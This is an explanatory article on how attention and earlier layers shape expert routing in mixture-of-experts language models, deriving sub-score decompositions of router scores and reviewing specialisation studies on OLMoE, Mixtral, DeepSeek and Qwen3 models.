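# How attention and earlier layers determine routing in mixture-of-experts language models

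## Mixture-of-experts layers, routers and the residual stream

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of a word, and uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Most layers contain several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. This reduces the computation needed per token. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token (Jiang et al., *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024).

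A few lines of algebra describe how a router chooses an expert. It is harder to explain why a given token goes to a given expert, because every earlier layer has contributed to the router's input vector.

### Inside a transformer block

These models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same general layout, numbered here from 0. The model keeps one vector for each token position, and in Mixtral this vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is a row from a learned table. Each block then changes the vector in two steps. Its attention layer first moves information between positions, so in "the bank of the river" the position of "river" can receive information from that of "bank". Its mixture-of-experts layer then processes each position separately.

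Both steps add to the vector and neither overwrites it. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to block $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ for the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ for the mixture-of-experts output. Then

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since the blocks only ever add, the vector that reaches the router of layer $\ell$ is the token embedding $t_i$ plus every output so far:

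$$h_i^{\ell} = t_i + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell} a_i^{c} + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell-1} m_i^{c}$$

The first sum has one more term than the second because attention comes before the mixture-of-experts layer in each block. In a model with 16 blocks, the last router's input is therefore a sum of 32 vectors: one embedding, 16 attention outputs and 15 mixture-of-experts outputs. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) identify this additivity as the property that lets researchers attribute a transformer's output to its parts.

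The attention outputs are themselves sums. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and for each head learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights $A_{i,p}$ that are positive and add up to one. It averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

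$$a_i^{\ell,h} = W_O^{\ell,h} \sum_{p \le i} A_{i,p}^{\ell,h}\, v_p^{\ell,h}$$

The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs. Only the heads carry information from earlier words to the current position, so any effect of context on routing must pass through at least one head, even if an expert transforms it afterwards.

### From the vector to a choice of experts

A sum of many vectors can have almost any length, so the block rescales it before the router receives it. RMS normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor, collected in the vector $\gamma$:

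$$u = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{j} h_j^2}$$

With the learned factors set to one, RMS normalization maps the example vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same result, roughly (0.85, 1.13), because it keeps a vector's direction but discards its overall length.

The router is usually a single matrix $W_G$ with one row $g_n$ for each expert. Its product with the normalised vector gives every expert a router score, which papers also call a router logit or an assignment score:

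$$s = W_G\,u, \qquad s_n = g_n \cdot u$$

The score is high when $u$ points in the same direction as the expert's row, and negative when it points away. The matrix holds very few of the model's parameters. Mixtral has 8 experts in each of its 32 layers, and all its routers together hold about one million of its 47 billion parameters.

Top-K selection keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores:

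$$J = \{\,n : s_n \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest of } s_1,\dots,s_N\,\}$$

Finally the softmax function, which also produces the attention weights, turns scores into positive weights, and the layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts $E_n$ in these proportions:

$$r_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad m = \sum_{n \in J} r_n\, E_n(u)$$

An expert outside $J$ contributes nothing, however narrowly it missed.

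Model families differ in which experts the softmax denominator sums over. For Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues sum over the selected experts only, whereas Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, sum over all of them. Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, and $K$ is 2. Both rules select the first two experts, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Mixtral's rule gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38, while OLMoE's gives them 0.53 and 0.32, which add up to only 0.85. The rule therefore does not affect which experts this layer selects, but it changes how much the layer writes into the residual stream, and so changes the input to later routers.

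### Four open models

*Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Wengang Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces routing in four open-weight models back to earlier parts of the network.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total | Parameters, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
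| OLMoE | 16 | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 16 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 32 | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 47 billion | 13 billion |

The parameter counts for OLMoE and Mixtral come from their developers. Those for DeepSeek-V2-Lite come from *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), and those for Qwen3 come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the Qwen3 model's number of attention heads and confirms that it has no shared experts. Wengang Li and colleagues list 7 billion active parameters for Mixtral, but its developers report 13 billion. This error does not affect Li and colleagues' routing results.

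DeepSeek-V2-Lite departs from the scheme above in two ways. Its layer 0 has an ordinary feed-forward network and no router, so only the other 26 layers route tokens. Each of those layers also has two shared experts, which process every token and write to the residual stream regardless of the router's scores. Mixtral's routing is unusually coarse because each layer selects 2 of only 8 experts. That allows 28 different pairs, compared with more than four billion possible sets of eight in an OLMoE layer.

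All four models are small by current standards. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That is about 21 times as many as Mixtral and 145 times as many as OLMoE. Whether routing in models of that size follows the patterns of these four is an open empirical question.

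### What the first studies of routing measured

The word "expert" suggests that each expert handles a different subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses the term "Specialisation Hypothesis" for the idea that mixture-of-experts models do well because each expert learns to handle a subset of the data or computations. The obvious test is to run labelled text through a model, record which experts each token goes to, and tabulate those choices against the labels. Most early work did some version of this.

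Evidence that experts specialise by topic was weak from the start. *ST-MoE* (2022) looked for experts devoted to particular languages in the encoder of a multilingual model and found none, although the experts did specialise in other ways. The paper attributed this partly to load balancing, which penalises uneven use of experts during training and so works against routing a whole language to one expert.

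Jiang and colleagues measured which experts Mixtral chose at layers 0, 15 and 31 on subsets of the Pile, a large collection of texts. Physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in very similar proportions. Only a synthetic set of mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject. The word "self" in Python code and the tokens that indent lines of code often went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. With random routing, two consecutive tokens would have the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. The measured rate was about 14% at layer 0 and between 24% and 28% at layer 15, depending on the kind of text.

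*OpenMoE* (2024) likewise found that most experts did not specialise by domain, though it found a fairly clear division between natural languages. It also found that many tokens went to the same few experts regardless of the surrounding text, which it called context-independent specialisation.

Muennighoff and colleagues found more domain specialisation in OLMoE. They measured an expert's specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens for which the router selects it, which would be 12.5% for every expert if routing were even. The first expert of layer 0 came close to 100% on arXiv papers, and the router also favoured certain experts for code from GitHub, while the load was much more balanced on generic web text. The same measurement on Mixtral again showed almost no specialisation. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts all started as copies of one dense model, which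 would have left them less room to diverge.

For each token in the vocabulary, they also measured the share of occurrences in which a given expert was the router's first choice. In layer 7, one expert received most of the non-alphabetic characters, another received geographical names, and a third received words such as "Jesus", "Quran" and "pray". In later layers, the choice of expert correlated more closely with the token the model was about to predict than with the token it had just received.

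In the most systematic of these early studies, *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) ran 5,000 English sentences with part-of-speech labels through six models, including OLMoE and Mixtral. For each part of speech, they ranked the experts in a layer by how many of those tokens they received, and computed the share that went to the top $K$. This share averaged 49% in OLMoE and 50% in Mixtral, whereas an even spread would give 12.5% and 25% respectively. The measure can overstate sensitivity to part of speech, because an expert that receives many tokens of every kind also raises the share. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing each expert's mix of parts of speech with that of the whole corpus, but they concede that it is hard to say what counts as a large value.

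A small classifier trained to predict a token's part of speech from only the list of experts the token had visited reached accuracies from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. Guessing the most common part of speech for each word form, without a model, gives a higher accuracy of 0.91. The list of experts clearly carries grammatical information, but a router that only recognised individual words could produce similar accuracies.

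Researchers still disagree about whether experts specialise by topic. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) report evidence for domain-specific experts across ten models. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found only a few strongly specialised experts for any domain in DeepSeekMoE, an earlier relative of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Herbst and colleagues think domain is the wrong unit of specialisation, and describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

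### From correlation to cause

It is hard to tell which property of text an expert responds to, partly because these properties are correlated. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a domain usually has its own distribution of words, so an expert that receives units of measurement will look like an expert on scientific papers. Part of speech and word form overlap in the same way. To separate two such properties using a table of counts, researchers must hold one fixed while varying the other.

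Even if an expert in layer 10 demonstrably received "self" whenever it occurred in Python code, the cause inside the model would still be unknown. The embedding of "self" might align with that expert's row in the router matrix, in which case context would hardly matter. An attention head might have brought in information from a "def" or an "import" further up the file. Or an expert in layer 2 might have responded to code and written a large vector to the residual stream that raises the layer-10 expert's score. All three explanations would produce the same routing counts, but the effects of removing the attention head or silencing the earlier expert would depend on which one is correct.

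Some early papers touched on this issue. Jiang and colleagues suggested that patterns were clearer in the first and last layers because the vectors there resemble the input and output embeddings, but they were guessing at the component responsible from layer depth alone. Antoine and colleagues deleted layers from the input to their part-of-speech classifier and found that, in three of the models, losing the early layers hurt performance most. This shows which layers are most useful for identifying part of speech, but it does not show what drove the routers, because the language model itself ran unchanged. Wengang Li and colleagues complain generally that earlier work studied correlations among experts, or between experts and tokens, and overlooked how routers interact with the rest of the model. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,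 recommends using both interventions on the model and statistical measures instead of relying on word clouds alone.

The router receives a single vector, the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so that vector alone doesn't show which components determined the selection. For example, (4, 1) could be (1, 2) plus (3, −1), or (2, 2) plus (2, −1), and the router would give the same scores either way. But a researcher who runs the model can save every term before the model adds it, then use the router's matrix to examine how much each term contributed to each expert's score.

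## Splitting a router score among earlier components

Wengang Li and colleagues divide each router score into parts, one for each component that added a vector to the residual stream before the router read it. A component can be the token embedding, an attention head, a whole attention layer, a single expert or a whole mixture-of-experts layer. The part of an expert's score that comes from one component is called a sub-score. The residual stream is normalised before the router reads it, and the calculation of sub-scores has to account for this. Without normalisation, it would only take dot products.

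### The split by layer

At one token position, whose index is omitted here, the input $h$ to the router of layer $\ell$ before normalisation is the sum of the token embedding $t$, the attention outputs $a^{0}, \dots, a^{\ell}$ and the mixture-of-experts outputs $m^{0}, \dots, m^{\ell-1}$. The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so without normalisation each term would have its own share of the score. RMS normalisation complicates this split because its divisor depends on all the terms together. Normalising each term separately would not solve the problem, because it would give all components about the same length, including those that had added almost nothing.

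Li and colleagues instead compute the divisor once, from the complete vector, and apply it to every term. Write $\rho = \mathrm{RMS}(h)$ for this number. The sub-score that a component with vector $c$ gives to expert $n$ is then

$$s_n(c) = g_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot c}{\rho}$$

Both $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are the same for every term, so the sub-scores add up to the router score:

$$s_n = s_n(t) + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell} s_n(a^{c}) + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell-1} s_n(m^{c})$$

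(Li and colleagues' own version of this equation starts both sums at layer 1. That must be a slip, because they number layers from 0 and report sub-scores from attention layer 0.)

They describe the shared divisor as an approximation, and defend it because it preserves each component's direction and the components' relative sizes. But the equation is exact, so the sub-scores sum to the router's actual score, up to rounding error. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) numerically checks the underlying sum of layer outputs in two Granite mixture-of-experts models and finds an error of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. That paper's formula multiplies each layer's output by a constant before adding it, and the sub-scores would need the same factor.

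The method takes little compute, because a single run of the model produces every vector it needs. In OLMoE, the router of layer $\ell$ receives $2\ell + 2$ terms, for a total of 272 across all 16 routers. With 64 experts per layer, that makes 17,408 sub-scores for each token.

### An example with four experts

The following example uses invented numbers. A layer selects two of its four experts, and three groups of components contribute to the scores.

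| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Attention | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Earlier experts | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Router score | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

The router selects experts 1 and 3. Subtracting the row for the earlier experts leaves scores of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which would select experts 1 and 2. So the token goes to expert 3 instead of expert 2 because of what earlier experts wrote to the residual stream. They raised expert 3's score by 0.6 and lowered expert 2's by 0.3, reversing expert 2's lead of 0.2.

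This subtraction is only arithmetic on saved numbers. Removing the earlier experts' vectors from the router's input would also change the RMS divisor, and the same two experts might not score highest.

### Heads, source tokens and selected experts

The same rule applies to anything that is itself a sum, such as an attention layer's output. Substituting the formula for a head's output gives

$$s_n(a^{c}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{p \le i} g_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot \left( W_O^{c,h} A_{i,p}^{c,h} v_p^{c,h} \right)}{\rho}$$

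where $i$ is the current position and $p$ a source position. Each term belongs to one head, one current token and one source token. This lets a researcher ask how much head 3 of layer 5 raised an expert's score by attending from "river" back to "bank". Li and colleagues write the formula for standard multi-head attention. Variants in which several heads share keys and values change how the model computes $v_p$, but the sum keeps its form.

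The source-token term for "bank" does not isolate the word itself, because the value vector at that position comes from the residual stream, where earlier heads may already have added information from preceding words. The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed. A head's weights add up to one, so blocking its attention to "bank" in a running model would increase its attention to other positions, and the term does not include that effect.

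A mixture-of-experts layer splits in the same way, into the outputs of the experts it selected:

$$s_n(m^{c}) = \sum_{j \in J^{c}} g_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot \left( r_j^{c}\, e_j^{c} \right)}{\rho}$$

Here $e_j^{c}$ is the output of expert $j$ in layer $c$, and $r_j^{c}$ is the weight that layer's router assigned to the expert. An expert's influence on later routing therefore depends on both its output and its router weight, and an expert that was not selected has a sub-score of zero. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the sum also needs terms for the shared experts and for the feed-forward network of layer 0.

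At this level of detail, the last router of OLMoE receives 377 terms: one from the embedding, 256 from attention heads, and 120 from the experts selected in the 15 earlier layers. At the 32nd token of a text, splitting each head's term by source token would turn the 256 head terms into 8,192.

One further step is possible. Each hidden neuron $z$ of an expert writes a fixed vector $d_z$, a column of the expert's output matrix, multiplied by a number that depends on the expert's input $u$:

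$$e_j = \sum_{z} d_z \,\big[\,\sigma(w^{g}_z \cdot u)\,(w^{u}_z \cdot u)\,\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function and $w^{g}_z$ and $w^{u}_z$ are rows of two input matrices. Li and colleagues give this equation but leave the neuron-level split to later work because of its potential complexity. Comparing tokens at this level would also be awkward. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* notes for a different analysis of neurons, each expert has its own set, so two tokens that go to different experts have no common neurons to compare.

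None of these splits extends through non-linear functions. The sum divides up an expert's output, but the activation function prevents dividing that output among the earlier components that add up to the expert's input. A sub-score therefore covers only what a component wrote directly into the residual stream, not its effects through intermediate layers.

### The same idea in dense models

Researchers had been splitting outputs in this way for several years in dense transformers, which have a single feed-forward network in each layer. Wengang Li and colleagues name several earlier works, the best known being *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage and colleagues (2021), which Herbst and colleagues credit with direct logit attribution. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final normalised vector with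 that token's row in an output matrix. Direct logit attribution divides this logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. Li and colleagues' method does the same for a router score, using the router matrix in place of the output matrix.

Treating the shared divisor as a constant comes from the same line of work. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a widely used trick that makes normalisation linear without changing the result. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar split by source token for each head's contribution to the output logits in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models.

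The shared divisor can also be misleading in dense models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of each attention head, found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. In the original GPT-2 model, the two differed on average by about 49% of the true effect. They agreed exactly in a version of the model without normalisation, so the divisor caused the whole discrepancy.

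An error of that size is a concern for a method meant to explain expert selection, though earlier evidence was more reassuring. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports that projecting neurons' outputs onto the logits without normalisation gave results that differed from the true direct effects only in magnitude. Errors in magnitude matter for routing only if they can change the order of the experts.

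### What happens when a component is removed

Li and colleagues do not give the following derivation, which is new here. Suppose a researcher subtracts a component's vector $c$ from the router's input and leaves every other vector as it was. The divisor changes from $\rho$ to $\rho' = \mathrm{RMS}(h - c)$, and expert $n$'s new score is

$$s'_n = g_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (h - c)}{\rho'} = \kappa\,\big(s_n - s_n(c)\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\rho}{\rho'}$$

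The expression in brackets is the original score minus the removed component's sub-score. The factor $\kappa$ is positive and the same for every expert, so it cannot change their order. For a linear router without a bias, the sub-scores therefore predict the new ranking and top-K selection exactly, although rounding could still decide a near-tie. The same holds for removing several components at once or replacing one vector with another, provided all the sub-scores use the original $\rho$.

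Li and colleagues write the routers of their four models as matrices without a bias. When they set a component's sub-scores to zero and re-rank the experts, the ranking is the same as if they had removed the component from that router's input.

The scores themselves are another matter. Rearranging the equation gives the true change in expert $n$'s score:

$$s_n - s'_n = \kappa\, s_n(c) + (1-\kappa)\, s_n$$

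This equals the sub-score for every expert only if $\kappa$ is 1. In the four-expert example, suppose that removing the earlier experts' output halves the RMS, so that $\kappa$ is 2. The new scores are then 2.4, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.6. Expert 1's score rises from 2.1 to 2.4, whereas subtracting the component's contribution of +0.9 would give 1.2. The router still selects experts 1 and 2, which also have the highest scores after subtraction alone.

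A similar calculation explains the 49% error in GPT-2. Removing a component's vector rescales everything that remains, so the measured effect includes this rescaling as well as the component's own contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured rescaling in a related setting, a search for "backup" attention heads that become more active after researchers disable other heads. With the later normalisation divisors frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of their apparent growth, so about a fifth of it depended on rescaling.

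The weights that softmax gives to the selected experts also depend on $\kappa$. With Mixtral's rule, which normalises over the selected experts only, scores of 1.2 and 1.1 give weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 2.2 gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The difference is small here, but it grows with the gap between the scores. Changing the weights also changes what the layer adds to the residual stream, so the exact result applies to one router's selection but not to later layers.

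An alternative to freezing the shared divisor is a tangent approximation, which uses the gradient of the normalisation step at the current input. *AtP* (2024) compares the two mathematically. A frozen divisor does better when the new vector has the same length as the old one or points in a very different direction, but it mostly does worse when the two vectors are close together. However, the tangent contributions of all the components add up to zero instead of to the score, because doubling $h$ leaves the normalised vector unchanged and the gradient in the direction of $h$ is therefore zero. The tangent contributions describe the effect of small changes, whereas the frozen-divisor sub-scores add up to the whole score.

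### Routers with a bias

The argument about rankings holds only if every part of the score scales by the same factor, which isn't the case in many newer models. The simplest exception is a router that adds a fixed bias $b_n$ to each expert's score. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) calls a single linear projection the standard router in modern open-weight models, and includes such a bias in its formula. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, the router adds the biases before it picks the 4 highest-scoring of 32 experts, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026).

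The split remains exact if the bias counts as one more term, which belongs to no component. But removing a component rescales the other terms and leaves the bias alone:

$$s'_n = b_n + \kappa\,\big(s_n - b_n - s_n(c)\big)$$

Suppose expert 3 in the example has a bias of 0.25, which raises its score to 1.75. Subtracting the earlier experts' sub-scores on paper gives 1.2, 1.1, 1.15 and 0.8, which predicts that the router will still choose experts 1 and 3. If the real removal doubles the remaining terms but leaves the bias at 0.25, the scores are 2.4, 2.2, 2.05 and 1.6. The router then chooses experts 1 and 2, because the bias is no longer large enough to raise expert 3 above expert 2.

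The saved vectors are enough to calculate $\rho'$, so a researcher can fix this by putting the correct $\kappa$ into the equation, without running the model again. How often the correction would change the predicted selection in gpt-oss-20b depends on how large the model's biases are compared with the gaps between scores.

DeepSeek-V3 instead adds its bias after a sigmoid function has mapped each router score to an affinity between 0 and 1 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The model selects the experts with the highest sums of affinity and bias, then computes their weights from the original affinities, so the bias affects only the selection. To balance load, the developers adjust each expert's bias during training according to how many tokens that expert has recently received.

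Sub-scores still add up to the raw score before the sigmoid. Their relation to the selection is looser, because the order of the raw scores no longer settles which experts win. Even a component that gives every expert the same sub-score can now affect the outcome. In the four-expert example, attention adds 1.0 to every score. With a plain linear router, removing it would change nothing about the selection. Now apply the sigmoid and give expert 2 a selection bias of 0.15, keeping the divisor fixed to isolate the effect:

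| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity plus bias, with attention | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 1 and 2 |
| Affinity plus bias, without attention | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1 and 3 |

The sigmoid flattens at high values, so raising all the raw scores together shrinks the difference between the affinities of experts 2 and 3, and the bias of 0.15 becomes large enough to change which of the two is selected. Because the sub-scores alone do not determine the selection in such a model, a researcher has to recompute the biased affinities with and without the component.

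DeepSeek kept the selection bias in its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus function, $\sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{s})}$. This function rises without limit but is still non-linear, so the same difficulty remains. The new models also use hash routing in their first few blocks, where a predefined function selects experts from the token's identity. Earlier components therefore cannot affect the selection in these blocks, and there is no learned preference to explain.

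In extreme cases, selection biases can make the router's scores irrelevant. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with DeepSeek's balancing method on very sparse models. The biases in the lower layers kept growing during training until they dominated the scores, and the expert with the highest bias then received nearly all the tokens. Even a perfectly accurate division of the router scores in such a layer would not explain where the tokens went.

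### Routers with several layers or extra inputs

Li and colleagues say in a footnote that their method also applies to routers that compute scores with a multilayer network, but they discuss only linear routers. The claim needs qualification for models like Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B, which replaces the router matrix with several steps. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), its router projects the residual stream down to 256 dimensions, averages the result with the routing representation from the previous layer, and passes it through a three-layer network to score 16 experts. Projection and averaging are linear, so a researcher can divide the averaged vector among the earlier components, but the three-layer network is not linear, so the final scores can't be divided the same way.

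A single hidden unit can show the problem. Suppose two components contribute 2 and −3 to a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. With both components present, the output is 0. Removing the first leaves it at 0, while removing the second raises it to 2. No pair of fixed sub-scores can both add up to the actual output and predict the effect of each removal. Researchers can still remove components one at a time from the input of a router with such units and see which experts it selects, but the results do not divide the score among the components.

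Other designs give the router information from outside the residual stream. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) proposes a router that reads a window of recent attention weights along with the hidden state. Attention would then influence routing through the weights themselves as well as through the vectors that heads write to the stream, but the standard decomposition includes only the vectors.

### Normalised outputs and several residual streams

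In Arcee's Trinity Large, each attention or mixture-of-experts layer has a second normalisation step that rescales the layer's output before it is added to the residual stream (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Researchers can still split the router score by layer if they save each output after this step. Removing a whole layer's output from the router's input still rescales the other contributions equally, so a linear router without a bias would rank the experts as predicted.

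Individual heads and experts are harder to handle. Dividing the output of such a layer among its heads requires a second frozen divisor, $\rho_2$, the RMS of that layer's raw output. The sub-scores still add up correctly, but removing one head before the second normalisation changes $\rho_2$, which rescales the other heads in the same layer but not the rest of the stream. The remaining sub-scores no longer share a single factor, so the predicted ranking can be wrong. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, each head's vector enters the sum without this extra step, so the problem does not arise.

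*DeepSeek-V4* departs further from the standard design, with four parallel residual streams for each token. Write $X_l$ for the matrix whose four rows are the streams before sublayer $l$, which is either an attention or a mixture-of-experts layer. The update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The read map $A_l$ combines the four streams into one input vector, the write map $C_l$ distributes the sublayer's output $F_l$ over the streams, and the matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams as they pass by. All three depend partly on the token. Earlier outputs no longer reach a later router with equal weight, but applying the update repeatedly shows that the router's input is still a sum. The output of sublayer $k$ enters the input of sublayer $l$ with the weight

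$$w_{l,k} = A_l\, B_{l-1} B_{l-2} \cdots B_{k+1}\, C_k$$

This product is a single number, and in an ordinary residual stream it would always equal 1. A researcher who saves the three maps can multiply each component's vector by its weight and then compute sub-scores in the usual way. The token embedding has an especially simple weight. The four streams start out identical, and each row of every $B$ sums to one, so mixing leaves the embedding's part unchanged and its weight is just the sum of the four numbers in $A_l$. (The unrolling is also new here and does not come from the DeepSeek paper.)

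These weights could strongly affect how far a component's influence reaches. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the maps in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. A typical layer effectively reads from about two of the four streams, and the preferred streams change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate 32 of the 44 read maps in layers 0–21, while streams 2 and 3 dominate 36 of the 42 in layers 22–42. An early expert that writes mostly to stream 0 might have little direct influence on late routers, even if its output points in exactly the right direction, unless the early layers mix that output into other streams.

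Removing a component is more complicated with four streams than with one. Subtracting its weighted vector from the router's final input, with the maps held fixed, preserves the earlier result except for the effects of the bias and the activation function. Subtracting the component from the streams also changes the read map $A_l$, which the model computes from them. This changes the relative weights of the four streams, so the common factor disappears.

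Some evidence suggests that holding the mixing matrices fixed would do little harm. Zhao and colleagues replaced each mixing matrix in layers 0–21 with its average over a sample of web text, which removed its dependence on the token, and the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 0.2%. Replacing the same matrices with ones that do no mixing raised perplexity by 41%. Predicting text therefore depends on the mixing, but very little on how it varies from token to token. They did not test whether the model still selected the same experts, and the 0.2% figure covers only the mixing matrices, not the read maps that determine each router's input.

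## Measuring how strongly a component promotes or inhibits experts

OLMoE has 17,408 sub-scores per token, which is too many to read individually. Wengang Li and colleagues therefore summarise the sub-scores that a component gives to the $N$ experts of a receiving layer (the layer whose router reads the component's vector). Their measures are easy to calculate, but some have misleading names.

### Score variance, APS, ANS and AARV

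Score variance measures how much a component's sub-scores differ from one expert to another:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s_n(c) - \bar{s}(c)\big)^2, \qquad \bar{s}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n(c)$$

The average positive score (APS) and average negative score (ANS) add up the sub-scores of each sign separately, so that they do not cancel:

$$\mathrm{APS}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(s_n(c), 0), \qquad \mathrm{ANS}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min(s_n(c), 0)$$

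Both formulas divide by the total number of experts, not by the number whose sub-scores have the relevant sign. A component therefore has an APS of about 0.016 whether it gives one of 64 experts a sub-score of 1 and the others 0, or gives all 64 a sub-score of 0.016.

The average absolute ranking variation (AARV) measures a change in the outcome. Set one component's sub-scores to zero, rank the experts again, and count how many places each of the $K$ originally selected experts has moved:

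$$\mathrm{AARV}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in J}\big|\mathrm{rank}(e) - \mathrm{rank}_{-c}(e)\big|$$

Here $J$ is the set of selected experts and $\mathrm{rank}_{-c}$ is the ranking without component $c$. In OLMoE, which selects 8 of 64 experts, AARV can range from 0 to 56. It would reach 56 if all eight selected experts fell to the bottom of the ranking.

The table applies these measures to the earlier example with four experts, of which the router selects experts 1 and 3.

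| Component | Sub-scores for experts 1 to 4 | Variance | APS | ANS | AARV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.025 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Attention | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier experts | 0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −1.2 | 0.675 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.5 |

Without the earlier experts' part, expert 1 stays first and expert 3 falls from second to third. The two selected experts move by 0 and 1 places, which gives an AARV of 0.5.

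For real models, Li and colleagues calculate variance, APS and ANS at each position in short web texts, then average over positions and texts. They report the first position separately because its sub-scores follow a very different pattern.

### Why variance, and why length is not enough

The argument for variance starts with components that give every expert the same sub-score, as attention does in the example. Such a component has zero variance, and removing it doesn't change the differences between the experts' scores, so their ranking stays the same. Li and colleagues then assume that a component with more variance has more influence. This is plausible, but their proof covers only the case of zero variance.

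They also relate variance to the length of the component's vector. With the normalisation divisor $\rho$ held fixed, multiplying the vector by $\alpha$ multiplies every sub-score by $\alpha$ and the variance by $\alpha^2$, so a vector twice as long has four times the variance. Length also sets an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) \le \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\lVert W_G\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\rVert_F^2}{\rho^2}\,\lVert c \rVert^2$$

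The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A vector's length therefore limits how high its variance can be, but even a long vector can have zero variance. For example, suppose a router has two experts whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and ignore normalisation. The vector (5, 0) gives both experts a sub-score of 5, so its variance is 0. The vector (0, 1) is a fifth as long but gives them sub-scores of 1 and −1, so its variance is 1.

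Li and colleagues compared the lengths of layer outputs in OLMoE with their score variances. The longest vectors tended to come from late layers, but among the attention layers, layer 0 had the highest variance, measured at the router of the same block. They concluded that a long vector need not have a high variance, so ranking components by length alone would produce a different list from ranking them by variance.

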